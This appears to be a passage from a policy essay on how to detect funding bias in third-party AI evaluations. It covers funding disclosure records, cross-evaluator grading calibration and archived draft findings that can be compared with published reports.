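The most basic record is a dated account of support, including the start and end of each contract, the fee, the value of any free computing, the access provided and whether the developer could withdraw the support. *IBIB* (2026), a comparison of eleven business AI systems by employees of the software company Iterate.ai, has an unusually complete disclosure. Iterate.ai, which competes with some of the vendors, paid for the study, including $245.99 for running the models. No vendor supplied credits, discounts, free use or early access, and none saw the results before publication. The disclosure doesn't make the comparison neutral,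 but a researcher can use it to decide which group the comparison belongs in.

Evaluators should also record what they tested. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to a stated version, purpose and set of conditions, and evaluators to list what they left out. A researcher could use these details to find assessments similar enough to pair. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada similarly asks for enough detail to judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, to repeat it.

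A common scale would require more cooperation. Evaluators could agree on written definitions for five grades of severity and, twice a year, all grade the same set of old transcripts. If one evaluator's grades of those transcripts fell by 0.3 between two rounds, researchers would know that its general standards had changed. They could then separate that change from any extra leniency toward a developer that had just begun to pay it.

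Draft findings would provide the most direct evidence. Before a developer sees a report, the evaluator could deposit a dated copy with a university or another outside body that agrees to keep it confidential. The evaluator would later add the published version and a reason for each change, such as a factual correction, a trade secret or a disagreement over wording. If paid evaluators weakened more findings than unpaid evaluators did after developers' comments, and the corrections didn't explain the difference, that would be good evidence of softening. The archive could also record access requests that developers refused and assessments that they abandoned.

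An evaluator that wants to please a developer may soften a finding before writing it down, so comparing drafts with published reports would tend to understate the softening. Asking evaluators to deposit raw transcripts and test scores as well would help, because another team could then grade the same evidence without knowing who paid for the evaluation.
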